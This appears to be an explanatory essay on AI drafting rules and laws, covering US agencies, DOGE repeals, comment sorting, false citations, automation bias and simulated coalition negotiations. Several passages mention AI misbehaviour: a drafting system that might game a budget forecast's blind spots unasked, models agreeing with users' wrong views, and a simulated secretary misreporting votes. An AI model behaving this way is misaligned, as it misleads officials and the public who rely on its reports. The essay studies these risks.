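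Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, proposes a more cautious use of the technology in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). He thinks models can do useful work of the kind junior staff do, such as reviewing research, arguing against a proposal and improving its prose. But he thinks agencies should use them only as far as people can check their output, and not for tasks where checking would take as long as doing the work. A government lawyer can verify a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but verifying that it is consistent with every relevant decision would mean doing the research again.

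By that test, the department's 20-minute draft saves less time than it seems to. If a proposal needs three months of expert checking, the department could meet its 30-day target only with many more experts or much less checking, and it was losing experts.

Four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica that they knew of no plan to use AI in rulemaking at other agencies, and two doubted the "point of the spear" claim. One called it "very much a marketing thing". But by April 2026, according to Ascher, the Treasury had reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents.

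### What the department has issued

DOT had used AI to draft a then-unpublished rule for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to a staffer briefed on it. The public doesn't know which rule it was or whether the department later published it.

The department has kept issuing proposals. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* lists at least six proposals between 6 July and 14 September, on subjects such as emergency medical kits, pilots with diabetes and air traffic near President Donald J. Trump International Airport. The list gives titles and deadlines, so it doesn't show how officials wrote the proposals. Six proposals in ten weeks is not a flood, although the FAA is only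 one part of the department.

The best evidence about speed is a rule the Department of Transportation made about its own rulemaking, *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026). The department proposed the rule on 16 May 2025 and closed comments a month later. It received only 18 comments, most of them supportive, and made few changes, but it didn't publish the final rule until 27 April 2026, more than ten months after comments closed. The published explanation gives no reason for the delay, but 18 comments can hardly have needed ten months of writing, so cutting the first draft to 20 minutes would have made little difference.

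That rule also makes some rulemaking slower. Rules that would cost the economy at least $100 million a year, or 75,000 jobs over five years, now need an extra round of public notice and may need formal hearings. A rule that only removes requirements will rarely cross these thresholds. For every significant new regulation, officials must also identify at least ten existing burdens to remove. Another 2026 rule, on unfair and deceptive practices in aviation, makes it easier for opponents to get a hearing, according to Crowell & Moring's *A Busy Week for Aviation Regulatory Developments*. The department is protecting businesses from expensive new rules while looking for faster ways to write rules, so AI should speed up repeal more than new regulation.

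A Department of Transportation (2026) AI policy dated 26 August requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used for "a final DOT action document". The policy doesn't define that phrase, so it isn't clear whether a proposed rule counts. Its effective date still read "JULY XX, 2026". The requirement improves on the demonstration in December, but validation needs staff. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the Agriculture Department, said in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because his agency no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was speaking about AI agents in general, not about rulemaking, but rule writers face the same shortage.

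### Using AI to remove rules

In July 2025 The Washington Post reported on a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led in early 2025. The presentation proposed using AI to eliminate half of the roughly 200,000 federal regulations that DOGE counted. One slide read "Writing is automated," and attorneys would edit the documents.

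Checking 100,000 repeals at five hours each would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 lawyers working for a year. That is feasible for the federal government, but five hours is very little time to find out why a rule exists and who relies on it.

A DOGE associate, Christopher Sweet, built a tool called SweetREX and pitched it to the housing department, with plans to extend it to other agencies. The plan was for the largest automated repeal in American history, but there is almost no public record of what the tool did. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes such uses of AI, says it is unclear whether DOGE ever used it, and the housing department has not commented.

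Two states have gone further in practice. Ohio started using AI to search its administrative code in 2020. Its legislature set the goal in a 2022 law that required agencies to cut their regulatory restrictions by 30% by mid-2025, and a committee of legislators reviews agencies' rule changes. In Virginia the instruction came from the governor, Glenn Youngkin, who in July 2025 ordered all state agencies to use a system from the start-up Vulcan Technologies, with the aim of cutting regulation by a third, according to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* Vulcan's chief executive disputes the article's claim that the company also works for the US Department of Education.

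The two states used similar technology, but Ohio's legislators had voted for the cuts and could object to individual ones. Ohio's approach is much better for anyone who wants to keep bargaining in the process. It doesn't guarantee good cuts, since a target for removing text rewards bad cuts as well as good ones. A model asked to find unnecessary rules will probably find some, because models tend to follow the lead of whoever writes the prompt. Ascher suggests that reviewers should see the prompts alongside the results and that prompts should ask for objections first.

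The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey warned that using AI to update regulations might compromise transparency and accountability, according to The Regulatory Review's *Robots Reviewing Agency Rules* (2021). Companies and the public can sometimes find out why an official proposed a repeal, but it is harder to find out why a model flagged one rule and not another.

### Public comments

The public can use AI to write comments, and agencies can use it to read them. *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry's memo for Public Citizen, reports that Southern California's main air pollution authority received more than 20,000 AI-generated comments opposing a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances, and then rejected the plan. The comments may not have decided the vote, because gas appliances are controversial and the authority would have faced opposition anyway.

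A federal agency making a rule must respond to significant points in public comments and is supposed to weigh those points rather than count votes, so 20,000 copies of one argument should count about as much as a single good statement of it. A large volume of comments can still do damage. Ryan Calo, a law professor whom McQue interviewed, fears that agencies will start to ignore comments because they can't tell which are real, and that comments from people the rule affects will get lost.

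Agencies have started to use AI to sort public comments on proposed rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

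An agency that only measures the sentiment of public comments can miss objections it needs to answer. A pipeline engineer might support a rule but mention in her sixth paragraph that one of its pressure limits is unsafe. A tool that files her comment under "supports" would label it correctly but miss her warning. Missing even one objection can stop a rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put an air pollution rule on hold because the agency probably hadn't adequately answered a concern raised in the comments.

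A model asked to find every distinct argument would do much better and could spot a good point from a member of the public that a tired official might miss. Ascher sensibly proposes testing the tool by running it on comments from past rulemakings and comparing its summary with the one officials wrote. People without lawyers could also benefit if AI helps them turn a real problem into a comment the agency has to answer.

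### Courts, Congress and the archives

The strongest legal check is the requirement that agencies make reasoned decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can strike down a rule, or the repeal of one, if the agency ignored important evidence or failed to explain its choice. In the leading case, from 1983, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Transportation Department hadn't given adequate reasons for cancelling a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. Each of DOGE's proposed repeals would need an explanation that could survive the same test.

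AI can both help and hurt an agency defending a rule in court. It can write a polished explanation, and judges may find it hard to tell whether the reasons given came before or after the decision. But an official who can't say why the model produced a number can't easily defend it. The University of Florida's Hans van Oostrom told Bloomberg that it generally isn't possible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. Former federal officials warned in the same report that courts might overturn rules made with AI, though as of August 2026 they had no judgment to cite. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, treat it as an open legal question whether agencies that rely on AI can meet the Act's requirements.

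Courts also act only when somebody sues, so an agency that issues three times as many weak rules may lose more cases and still end up with more of them in force.

The Supreme Court strengthened another limit in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended Chevron deference. Judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, however much argument the agency produces. That makes it riskier for agencies to stretch an old law to cover a new subject, including through imaginative readings that AI helps them find. Agencies still have plenty of room where Congress has clearly given them discretion, for example by telling them to set "appropriate" standards.

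*Loper Bright* has limited the rules executives can add under old statutes, but it has also given the Trump administration a new reason to repeal existing ones. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to look for rules that were unlawful under ten Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*, and to repeal them without notice and comment where the law allowed. AI can quickly search thousands of rules for doubtful readings of a statute.

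Congress can also overturn agency rules under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Agencies must send Congress their rules, and for a limited period a simple majority in each chamber can pass a resolution overturning a rule, with no filibuster in the Senate. But the president can veto the resolution, and presidents don't usually approve overturning their own agencies' rules. Congress overturned one rule in the Act's first 20 years, in 2001, then 16 in 2017–18, three in 2021 and at least 16 in 2025. All of these followed a change in the president's party.

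The Act thus works well against rules issued late in a previous president's term but is nearly useless against the current president's rules. It is also a slow way to overturn many rules, since each resolution covers one rule and can take up to ten hours of Senate debate. Overturning 100 rules could take 1,000 hours, roughly as long as the Senate sits in a year.

The remaining check is the rulemaking record, because people can't challenge the use of AI in a rule unless they know about it. In late 2025, lawyers said it was hard to get details of how agencies were using AI (Rodriguez, 2025, *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns*). Agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but an entry like "categorises comments" doesn't show what happened in a particular rulemaking.

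In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher argues that the APA may already entitle the public to more disclosure. Courts have required agencies to disclose the critical facts behind a proposal and to explain the assumptions in any computer model they use. His organisation tested the argument by commenting on a proposed rule about the status of federal employees and asking whether officials had used AI, which product, with what prompts, and how they had checked the results. He concedes that these disclosure duties may not cover every use of AI. A model that suggests a pollution limit is much more like the computer models in the older cases than one that corrects grammar.

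In August 2026 the National Archives, which sets the rules for keeping federal records, issued guidance on AI. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies should keep AI material if they rely on it in decisions, use it for official business, circulate it to colleagues or put it into an agency system. They don't need to keep material that an employee used only for "personal convenience", such as unused query results. Each agency decides which category its material belongs in.

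For a rule drafted with Gemini, the prompts and the first draft should clearly count as records, but the procedure for saving them is weak. Under the Transportation Department's policy, its AI systems automatically delete prompts and outputs after seven days, and employees must move any records into another system before then. An official who discards the prompt that asked for "a rule that repeals this requirement" as a convenience may be breaking the guidance, but little evidence will remain. White House review and publication normally take much longer than a week, so any unsaved prompts will be gone by the time the public first sees a proposal.

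## Who gains when one system drafts a law and forecasts its effects?

Once an official has discarded the prompts, readers see only the finished text and its supporting analysis. If one AI system produced both, the minister who signs may know little more than the public about why a provision is there or why the estimated costs are so low. Preparing those documents gives people with no formal authority to make a law power over it. The vendor that built the system, the office that set it up, or the minister who asked for the draft may gain. It is also possible that nobody in particular gains, if the model's training skews its drafts in a way no one chose.

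The office that sets up the system probably gains most, at least where nobody outside it has the same data. Direct evidence from inside ministries is scarce, so this judgment is based on history, experiments with ordinary users and a few public embarrassments.

### The emperor's secretaries

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) finds the pattern in imperial China. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to keep all executive power for himself. No emperor could read every report and request that officials sent in, so secretaries read them and attached a proposed reply to each on a slip. Only the emperor could approve a reply, in red ink, or replace it. According to the dynasty's official history, "whatever the Cabinet proposes, the Emperor approves".

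A ruler could approve a draft with a stroke of the brush, but to reject it he had to read the papers, find a better answer and write it out, so a draft that looked competent usually stood. Niu calls a ruler's inability to check what reaches him the "verification gap", and argues that AI widens it because its drafts read well even when they are wrong.

Drafting gave the Ming grand secretaries a large advantage, but they still had to bargain to use it. They depended on palace eunuchs, who often wrote the red-ink replies on the emperor's behalf. Zhang Juzheng, the most powerful secretary of the 1570s, kept his position partly through an alliance with the chief eunuch. Scholars working for the next dynasty compiled the official Ming history, so its account may be biased.

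Under the Tang, an earlier dynasty, emperors used eunuchs to carry urgent military orders, and the eunuchs gained an advantage as they gradually came to decide which reports the emperor read first. In Niu's example, news of a famine reaches the emperor after he has approved a military campaign, so he decides without considering the famine even though nobody has lied to him. AI drafting systems often use a search tool that picks a few documents from a large collection, and the user rarely sees what the tool left out.

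The 0-to-100 spending scale illustrates how large such advantages might be. Suppose a minister may set spending at any level and would choose 50, while her drafting office wants 100. Rewriting a draft takes days, which she thinks is worthwhile only if it moves the figure by more than 10 points, so the office drafts 60 and she accepts it. If the office also convinces her that 70, 80 and 90 are the only workable options, she picks 70.

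A minister who notices a figure of 60 in a draft law can have AI change it to 50 within a minute. Noticing it is harder, because the figure may depend on a definition on page 312, which she will find only by reading that far or by asking another AI system and trusting the answer.

Niu also looked for the effect in data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. If digitised administrations absorb their failures before outsiders notice, AI failures should become public less often in those states. Niu checked whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, had any entry for each country and year, and compared this with the country's United Nations score for online government services (from 0 to 1) a year earlier. A 0.1 rise in the score was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded failure.

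That is weak support for the theory. The result rests on 80 observations and is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It is significant under a different method, but that method can use only the six countries whose record changed from one year to another. The score measures how well people can deal with the government online, not whether officials let AI draft anything, and the database covers AI failures of every kind. Niu concedes that a state with few recorded failures may simply have fewer failures.

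Niu's case histories are more persuasive. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent people automated demands to repay welfare debts, and a Dutch system wrongly marked parents as likely benefit fraudsters. Both governments scored very highly on digital services, and their systems harmed people for a long time before the public took much notice. These cases show that a digitised government can be slow to learn of its mistakes, but they were failures of enforcement, so they don't show that drafters can steer a minister.

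### Approving without checking

A legislator can sensibly approve a draft without checking it. Suppose checking takes her 5 units of effort and always finds any serious flaw, and approving a flawed draft does her harm equal to 30 units. If one draft in five is flawed, approving without checking does her 6 units of harm on average, so she checks every draft. If a better model cuts the rate to one in ten, the average harm falls to 3, so she stops checking. The better model has then raised the share of drafts that become flawed laws from zero to one in ten.

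She is still better off if the flaws occur at random. But a drafter who knows that she has stopped checking would put them in the drafts that matter most to him.

Experiments support parts of this picture. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and when they had a favourable view of AI. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites an older review of work in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people skip their own checks most when they are overloaded. Legislators are often overloaded when they face a long bill just before a vote.

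Training and motivation help people resist wrong advice from AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants did an easy identification task, sometimes with wrong advice from an AI system. About 18% of the general public followed the wrong advice, compared with 8% of cadets at West Point, the US military academy, after adjustment for differences such as age and trust in AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. When experts did something like their real job, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent.

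Lawyers who draft statutes should therefore be harder to mislead than the headline figures suggest. A legislator voting on a bill outside her expertise, with forty other bills to read that week, probably behaves more like the online workers.

AI can also affect what the writer wants. In two experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had participants write about public issues while an assistant offered deliberately one-sided autocomplete suggestions (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, *Science Advances*, March 2026). The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and votes for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey afterwards, participants' own views had moved towards the assistant's position. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor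 telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), based partly on logs of 1,291 writing sessions, reports that people who write with AI suggestions spend less time thinking of their own ideas and more time judging and extending the AI's. Ramiro Rosário did something similar in Porto Alegre when he kept an AI-suggested 30-day deadline that he hadn't thought of.

These experiments probably overstate the effect on lawmakers. The researchers built the bias in on purpose, and a staffer usually knows the position of the member they are drafting for, who may have campaigned on it. The effect should be larger on the many details in a bill where nobody has a view yet, such as who pays for a stolen water meter.

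AI writing help could also hurt bargaining by making it harder for members to tell what their colleagues want. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from a leading AI model, and 11,091 readers judged them without knowing which ones had AI help. This help distorted readers' impressions of the writers and their opinions. A party leader who relied on a member's AI-assisted statement might therefore offer her the wrong concession.

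### False sources in official documents

False citations are among the easiest mistakes to check for, since anyone can look up whether an article exists, but governments have still published a number of them. South Africa published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April. At least six of its 67 sources were invented by AI, according to a civil rights group cited by the news site Rest of World, while DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) reports that at least 10% of the academic references were. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, admitted that his department had failed to spot them, which he called "a major embarrassment", according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026).

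Rest of World lists several other cases. A US government report on children's health in May 2025 cited studies that don't exist, and some of its links contained a tag associated with ChatGPT. The White House blamed formatting and posted a corrected version the same day. The consultancy Deloitte refunded part of its fee for an Australian government report with false references. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a 526-page health report the firm wrote for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which credited real researchers with studies they never wrote. In one report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong.

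In 2026 the US health department rewrote the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, requiring programmes to teach "body literacy" (how a healthy body works). A declaration in the resulting lawsuit said that five of the seven articles the department cited could not be found as cited, and that two seemed entirely made up. The judge remarked that such errors are a hallmark of AI-generated citations, but made no finding that officials had used AI. In August, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred the department from carrying out the policy until a final ruling. The decision was based mainly on other problems, including vague terms, evidence the department had ignored and its failure to explain why it had changed course.

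In most of these cases, outsiders found the errors after publication. The cases are weak evidence of how often officials miss false sources, because the ones officials delete before publication don't make the news. It is also unclear whether any of the false sources changed a policy, since people often add citations to support decisions they have already made.

The cases suggest that nobody checked any of the supporting evidence in those documents. A team that didn't look up its sources is unlikely to have examined a forecast's assumptions, which takes far longer. Newer models invent fewer citations, which is good but removes an easy clue that no one has checked the rest.

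### Choosing the assumptions

An impact analysis can have accurate figures throughout and still depend on a choice most readers won't notice. Suppose a flood barrier costs $100 million now and prevents $300 million of damage 25 years from now. Money in the future is worth less than money today, so analysts reduce future amounts by a fixed percentage a year, called the discount rate. At 3%, the $300 million is worth about $143 million today (300 / 1.03²⁵), which is $43 million more than the barrier costs. At 7%, it is worth about $55 million, which is $45 million less than the barrier costs.

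The barrier is worth building if the discount rate is below about 4.5%. An office that wanted to stop it could choose 7% without changing the engineers' estimates. The choice of rate is partly technical, because it depends on what else the money could earn, and partly a judgment about how much people today owe to people 25 years from now. Legislators would normally debate that judgment, but they can't if they see only a loss of $45 million.

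US administrations have openly disagreed about the discount rate. Guidance from 2003 told agencies to show results at both 3% and 7%. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023 with a main rate of 2%, at which the barrier gains $83 million, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version. They could dispute the rate because it was published. An AI system can use a rate from its standing instructions, or choose one itself, without outsiders knowing.

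Other assumptions in a forecast are harder to find than a discount rate, such as how many people will obey the law, which side effects to count, and what would happen without the law. Cary Coglianese, a law professor whom McQue interviewed, worries that policymakers may be "seduced" by the speed and polish of AI output, which doesn't show enough uncertainty.

If one system both drafts a bill and forecasts its effects, and it revises the bill until the forecast looks good, some of the improvement will come from provisions whose costs the forecast misses. A ten-year forecast, for instance, leaves out a cost that starts in year eleven. Legislators also write bills to suit the budget period. Congress made its 2001 tax cuts expire within ten years because Senate rules restrict bills that add to the deficit beyond that period. An AI system could try thousands of variations in an afternoon, and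 it might exploit gaps in the forecast without being asked. The United Arab Emirates intends to have one system both suggest changes to laws and track their effects, so the same blind spot could keep a bad law's problems from being noticed both before and after it passes.

### Two analysts, one model

Rival analysts protect legislators from hidden assumptions better than careful reading does. The US Congress set up its own budget office in 1974 because it didn't want to depend on the president's figures. If the government's analysts report a loss of $45 million on the flood barrier and the legislature's report a gain of $43 million, members learn that the result depends on the discount rate and can bargain over which rate to use.

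Much of that protection disappears if both offices use the same model. Suppose each office misses a serious flaw one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it one time in 25. If both rely on one model and share its blind spots, both could miss it one time in five, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Human analysts share blind spots too, since many trained on the same textbooks, so the real loss is smaller than this example suggests.

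Giving the same model opposite instructions may not restore the difference. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, used six model families to simulate 40 assemblies writing a constitution for a hypothetical community of AI agents. In each assembly, a single model played six or seven characters, including a libertarian and a communitarian, who proposed provisions, debated them and voted. Ricaud and Galushko sorted the resulting 627 clauses into 11 themes.

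Every model family covered the same basics, such as protection against arbitrary termination. Beyond those, each emphasized different topics, even though each had argued several sides of the question. Half of Z-AI's clauses were about freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% of GPT-OSS's. About 20% of DeepSeek's and Gemini's clauses were about prohibitions and harm, compared with around 8% of Mistral's and Z-AI's. Only 33 clauses mentioned humans, and Gemini and Mistral wrote 27 of them.

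Half of the assemblies also had a character called the Hegemon, whose job was to oppose the others. When Mistral and Elephant Alpha played all the parts, the Hegemon voted for every provision. An opposition party that criticised a bill using the same model the government used might get a similarly weak response, although its own people would know what they wanted to attack.

The task was unusual and very different from writing a tax code, and with 40 assemblies across six families, each pattern rests on only a handful of runs. The brief was also very open, and a ministry that specified every rate and deadline would leave a model much less room to follow its own pattern. The results matter most for whatever a brief leaves out, and few people can specify everything in a law.

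There is less evidence on forecasts and budgets. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide up social spending for Spain and Germany. The models' written justifications came in two styles, one focused on sums of money and the other on programmes. The choice of model may therefore affect the kind of argument a minister reads, whatever the figures.

### Vendor, office, minister or model

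The flood barrier shows how differently each possible holder of this power would use it.

| Who or what | How it could make the barrier look like a bad idea | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Release a new version that counts fewer long-term benefits | Customers can compare versions or switch, if they have the time and skill |
| The office that configures the system | Put a 7% rate in the standing instructions, or leave flood records out of the search collection | The minister or a rival office asks to see the settings |
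| The minister who commissions the draft | Ask for the case against the barrier and publish the answer as neutral analysis | Rival analysts, the press and the courts |
| The model's trained tendencies | Leave out effects that the prompt didn't mention, or agree with whatever view the prompt implied | Running several different models on the same question |

Vendors have the widest reach, because one change to a model affects every government that uses it. They also have their own interests, most obviously in laws on AI. Monique Priestley, the Vermont legislator, told McQue that she wonders whether a model's answers about the risks of AI will be honest. She was surprised when the model she asked gave her evidence that such systems are risky. Her experience is one anecdote, but no vendor is known to have skewed a draft law in its own favour. A vendor caught doing so would lose government customers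 everywhere.

A more ordinary danger is that governments come to depend on one provider. Virginia's governor has told all state agencies to use one start-up's system, and an outside provider has already switched off one parliament's model. McQue reports that FiscalNote, which says it has clients in all three branches of the US federal government, sells a product that helps draft legislation and forecasts what will happen to bills. The company hasn't disclosed which bodies use the product, so outsiders can't tell how many offices rely on the same predictions. Governments can reduce their dependence by learning to compare models. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) rates more than 30 models for government work in Dutch on quality, bias and efficiency, and presents the results for people without technical training. According to the paper, which models fit a government's values in local languages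 is largely an open question.

The configuring office has less reach than the vendor, but it knows which bill is coming and who will object, and it can change a setting for that bill alone. It can also have a large influence by accident. In Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies, the software ran the characters in alphabetical order of their file names, so the same one, an expert on digital rights, always spoke first. That character supplied 36% of the clauses with an identifiable source, while most of the others supplied about 15% each. The character playing a neutral secretary paid more attention to whoever spoke first, and it misreported some of the votes. If file names can have this much effect, an official who set out to favour one side would have little trouble doing so.

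These systems give ministers more power over their parliaments but may leave them worse informed. Niu cites research showing that models tend to agree with users' stated views even when those views are wrong. Priestley notes that legislators are often trying to build a case for something they already want to pass. A minister who asks why the barrier is a waste of money will get a persuasive answer, and after a few such answers she may believe that it is. The official who writes her prompts then has more influence than she realises.

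A model's own tendencies can shape a law without anyone intending it. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which compares six models' reasoning with Romanian legislators' stated reasons for their bills, notes that most commercial models lean left on tests of political orientation. It adds that these tests are abstract quizzes with little connection to legislative work, so they are a poor guide to how a model would draft a pension reform. A model may also write a policy discussion but refuse to write a short persuasive post, according to *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which concerns the 2026 Swedish election. A party whose arguments a model often refuses to write would have to do more work than its rivals.

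Ryan Calo, a law professor, told McQue that models trained on existing laws may push lawmakers towards past practice. That would benefit people who like the law as it is.

### Human drafters had this power first

Everything that makes an AI draft hard to resist also applied to drafts by human officials such as the Ming secretaries. Government lawyers set defaults, budget offices choose discount rates, and lobbyists hand part-time legislators finished bills. A minister in 1990 couldn't check most of what she signed either. If AI only replaces one set of unelected drafters with another, it may not take any power from elected politicians, and it could take some from lobbyists.

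A drafting office full of people contains some who disagree. A lawyer who thinks a clause is improper can object, leak it or resign. At the US Transportation Department, staff who doubted the plan to draft rules with Gemini described it to reporters. If AI lets an office draft with three people instead of thirty, the office has fewer potential objectors, and its head will find it easier to pick three who agree.

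But AI also makes it much easier to get a second opinion. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes how models can search more text than a team could read and help policymakers question human interpretations and look for bias. Few legislators have had their own economist. With the ministry's yearly costs and benefits for the flood barrier, any member could now use AI to find the 4.5% break-even rate in a minute and ask the minister why she chose 7%.

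This reply is strong where the ministry's figures are public. Human budget offices kept much of their influence because only they had the skills to recalculate a forecast, and AI has largely removed that barrier. But a member who has only the headline loss of $45 million can't recalculate anything, however good her model is. AI then adds to the ministry's advantage, because the ministry can use it to write a longer and more convincing report from data nobody else has.

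## Could AI agents bargain on behalf of legislators?

A member who can't recalculate the ministry's forecast still has a vote that the minister may need. The minister could use AI to simulate the negotiation and predict the outcome before offering the member anything for her vote. AI could also advise either of them during the talks, or mediate between them. In the most ambitious version, each would authorize an AI agent to make commitments on their behalf, and the agents would agree on the law themselves.

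Mistakes matter more as the AI's role grows. If the minister relies on a bad simulation, he makes an offer that the member turns down. If the member's agent has authority to commit and accepts a bad offer, she is bound by it. Researchers have tried all these uses, but with simulated parties, fictional bills and paid participants, not sitting legislators.

### Simulating a negotiation

Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, tried to reproduce the coalition agreement that the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld reached after Flanders' 2019 election. They trained a copy of Google's Gemma 3 model on each party's manifesto, so that it would argue for the party rather than answer neutrally. In each of 22 policy areas, the three agents stated their positions. A fourth agent, playing the formateur who leads Belgian coalition talks,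 drafted a compromise and revised it over four rounds. The researchers ran all the talks three times, and another AI model compared the resulting 2,629 provisions with the real agreement.

About 10% of the simulated provisions were in the real agreement, another 36% were partly there, and 54% were absent. In most partial matches, the agents had found the right commitment but added a made-up figure, deadline or institution. Some provisions were wholly invented, such as a target of 1.15% of national income for education that no manifesto contained. The simulation did best on education, where 23% of provisions matched fully, and worst on finance and the budget, where 1% did. Party leaders would probably most want a forecast of the budget terms, since these determine what the rest of the agreement can pay for.

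These figures are hard to judge because Van Mulders and colleagues leave comparisons with simpler set-ups to future work. The negotiation may have added little to what a careful reader could guess from the manifestos. Van Mulders and colleagues also took the list of policy areas from the real agreement. Predicting votes on a finished text seems much easier, since an earlier system cited in the paper predicted 91.8% of legislators' votes correctly.

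The choice of formateur also mattered, and both options tried built in an assumption about who should win. An ordinary model favoured moderate parties, even though the researchers had told it each party's voting power. They switched to N-VA's own model with instructions to act as a neutral broker, which kept the largest party's advantage.

*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulated budget talks between a parliamentary committee and the agency that would run a programme. Only the agency knew the true cost, and the committee couldn't verify the figure the agency gave it. They had five rounds to agree on the programme's size and budget. If they failed, the programme didn't go ahead. In theory, an agency that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer gets a programme one to two times the size that would be best for the committee. The reasoning is the same as for the agenda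 setter who gets spending of 80 when the deciding member wants 50.

| Model playing both sides | Talks that ended in agreement | Programme size (committee's best = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 0.97 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 1.45 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 73% | 1.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | 0.17 |

Two of the four models produced results clearly within the range that theory predicts. But under the same rules, changing the model changed the programme's size from about a sixth of what was best for the committee to nearly double it. These are small open models, and larger ones may differ less. If a ministry used one of these models to decide how much to ask for, the answer would still depend as much on the model as on the committee.

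Simulated bargaining can also look realistic but produce unrealistic outcomes. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric 2026), five agents bargained over a regulation for up to 15 turns, after which an authority decided any unresolved issues. The set-up imitates negotiated rulemaking, in which a US agency invites affected groups to agree on a rule before it issues one. Real groups reach full consensus in about a third of these proceedings. The simulated groups agreed in only 1 of 315 runs without notes. When the agents wrote themselves short notes on concessions and open issues, they agreed in 141 of 180 runs, nearly always by compromising, which isn't how people behave either.

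The most misleading results came from DeepSeek V3.2 with its reasoning mode on. In a scenario about electricity cuts, its agents softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs, and no two runs followed the same path, but all 15 ended without agreement. Anyone who checked only whether the talks looked varied and lifelike would have trusted the simulation. Newer models may do better, but they too should be judged by Andric's test of whether a simulation's outcomes resemble those that people reach.

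### Advising and mediating

People seem to like that AI advice keeps them in charge. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played trading games in groups of three, using coloured chips that each player valued differently. The same AI model served as an adviser that suggested moves in one game, a coach that commented on the player's own ideas in another, and a delegate that could act for the player in a third. Participants preferred the adviser to the delegate by 44% to 19%, but the groups' total gains rose significantly only in the games with the delegate. The AI's proposals were better than the players' in every game, but players often changed or ignored them when using the adviser or the coach.

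This finding may not carry over to legislatures, so members would not necessarily do better by stepping aside. In the game, the chips had fixed values that the AI knew, so overriding a good suggestion was usually a mistake. A legislator who rejects her AI adviser's compromise may be remembering a promise to a hospital in her district that she never told it about. The "human filter," as Zhu and colleagues call it, wastes money in their game, but in lawmaking it also lets members refuse a deal.

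A mediator tries to help all sides at once. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on British participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). In groups of about five, each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model then wrote many candidate group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, to choose which statements to show. Participants ranked those statements and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system then revised.

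In 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants with brief training and the promise of a bonus, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. The task also involved opinions rather than deals, so nobody had to give up money or a policy to sign the statement, whereas a coalition partner does.

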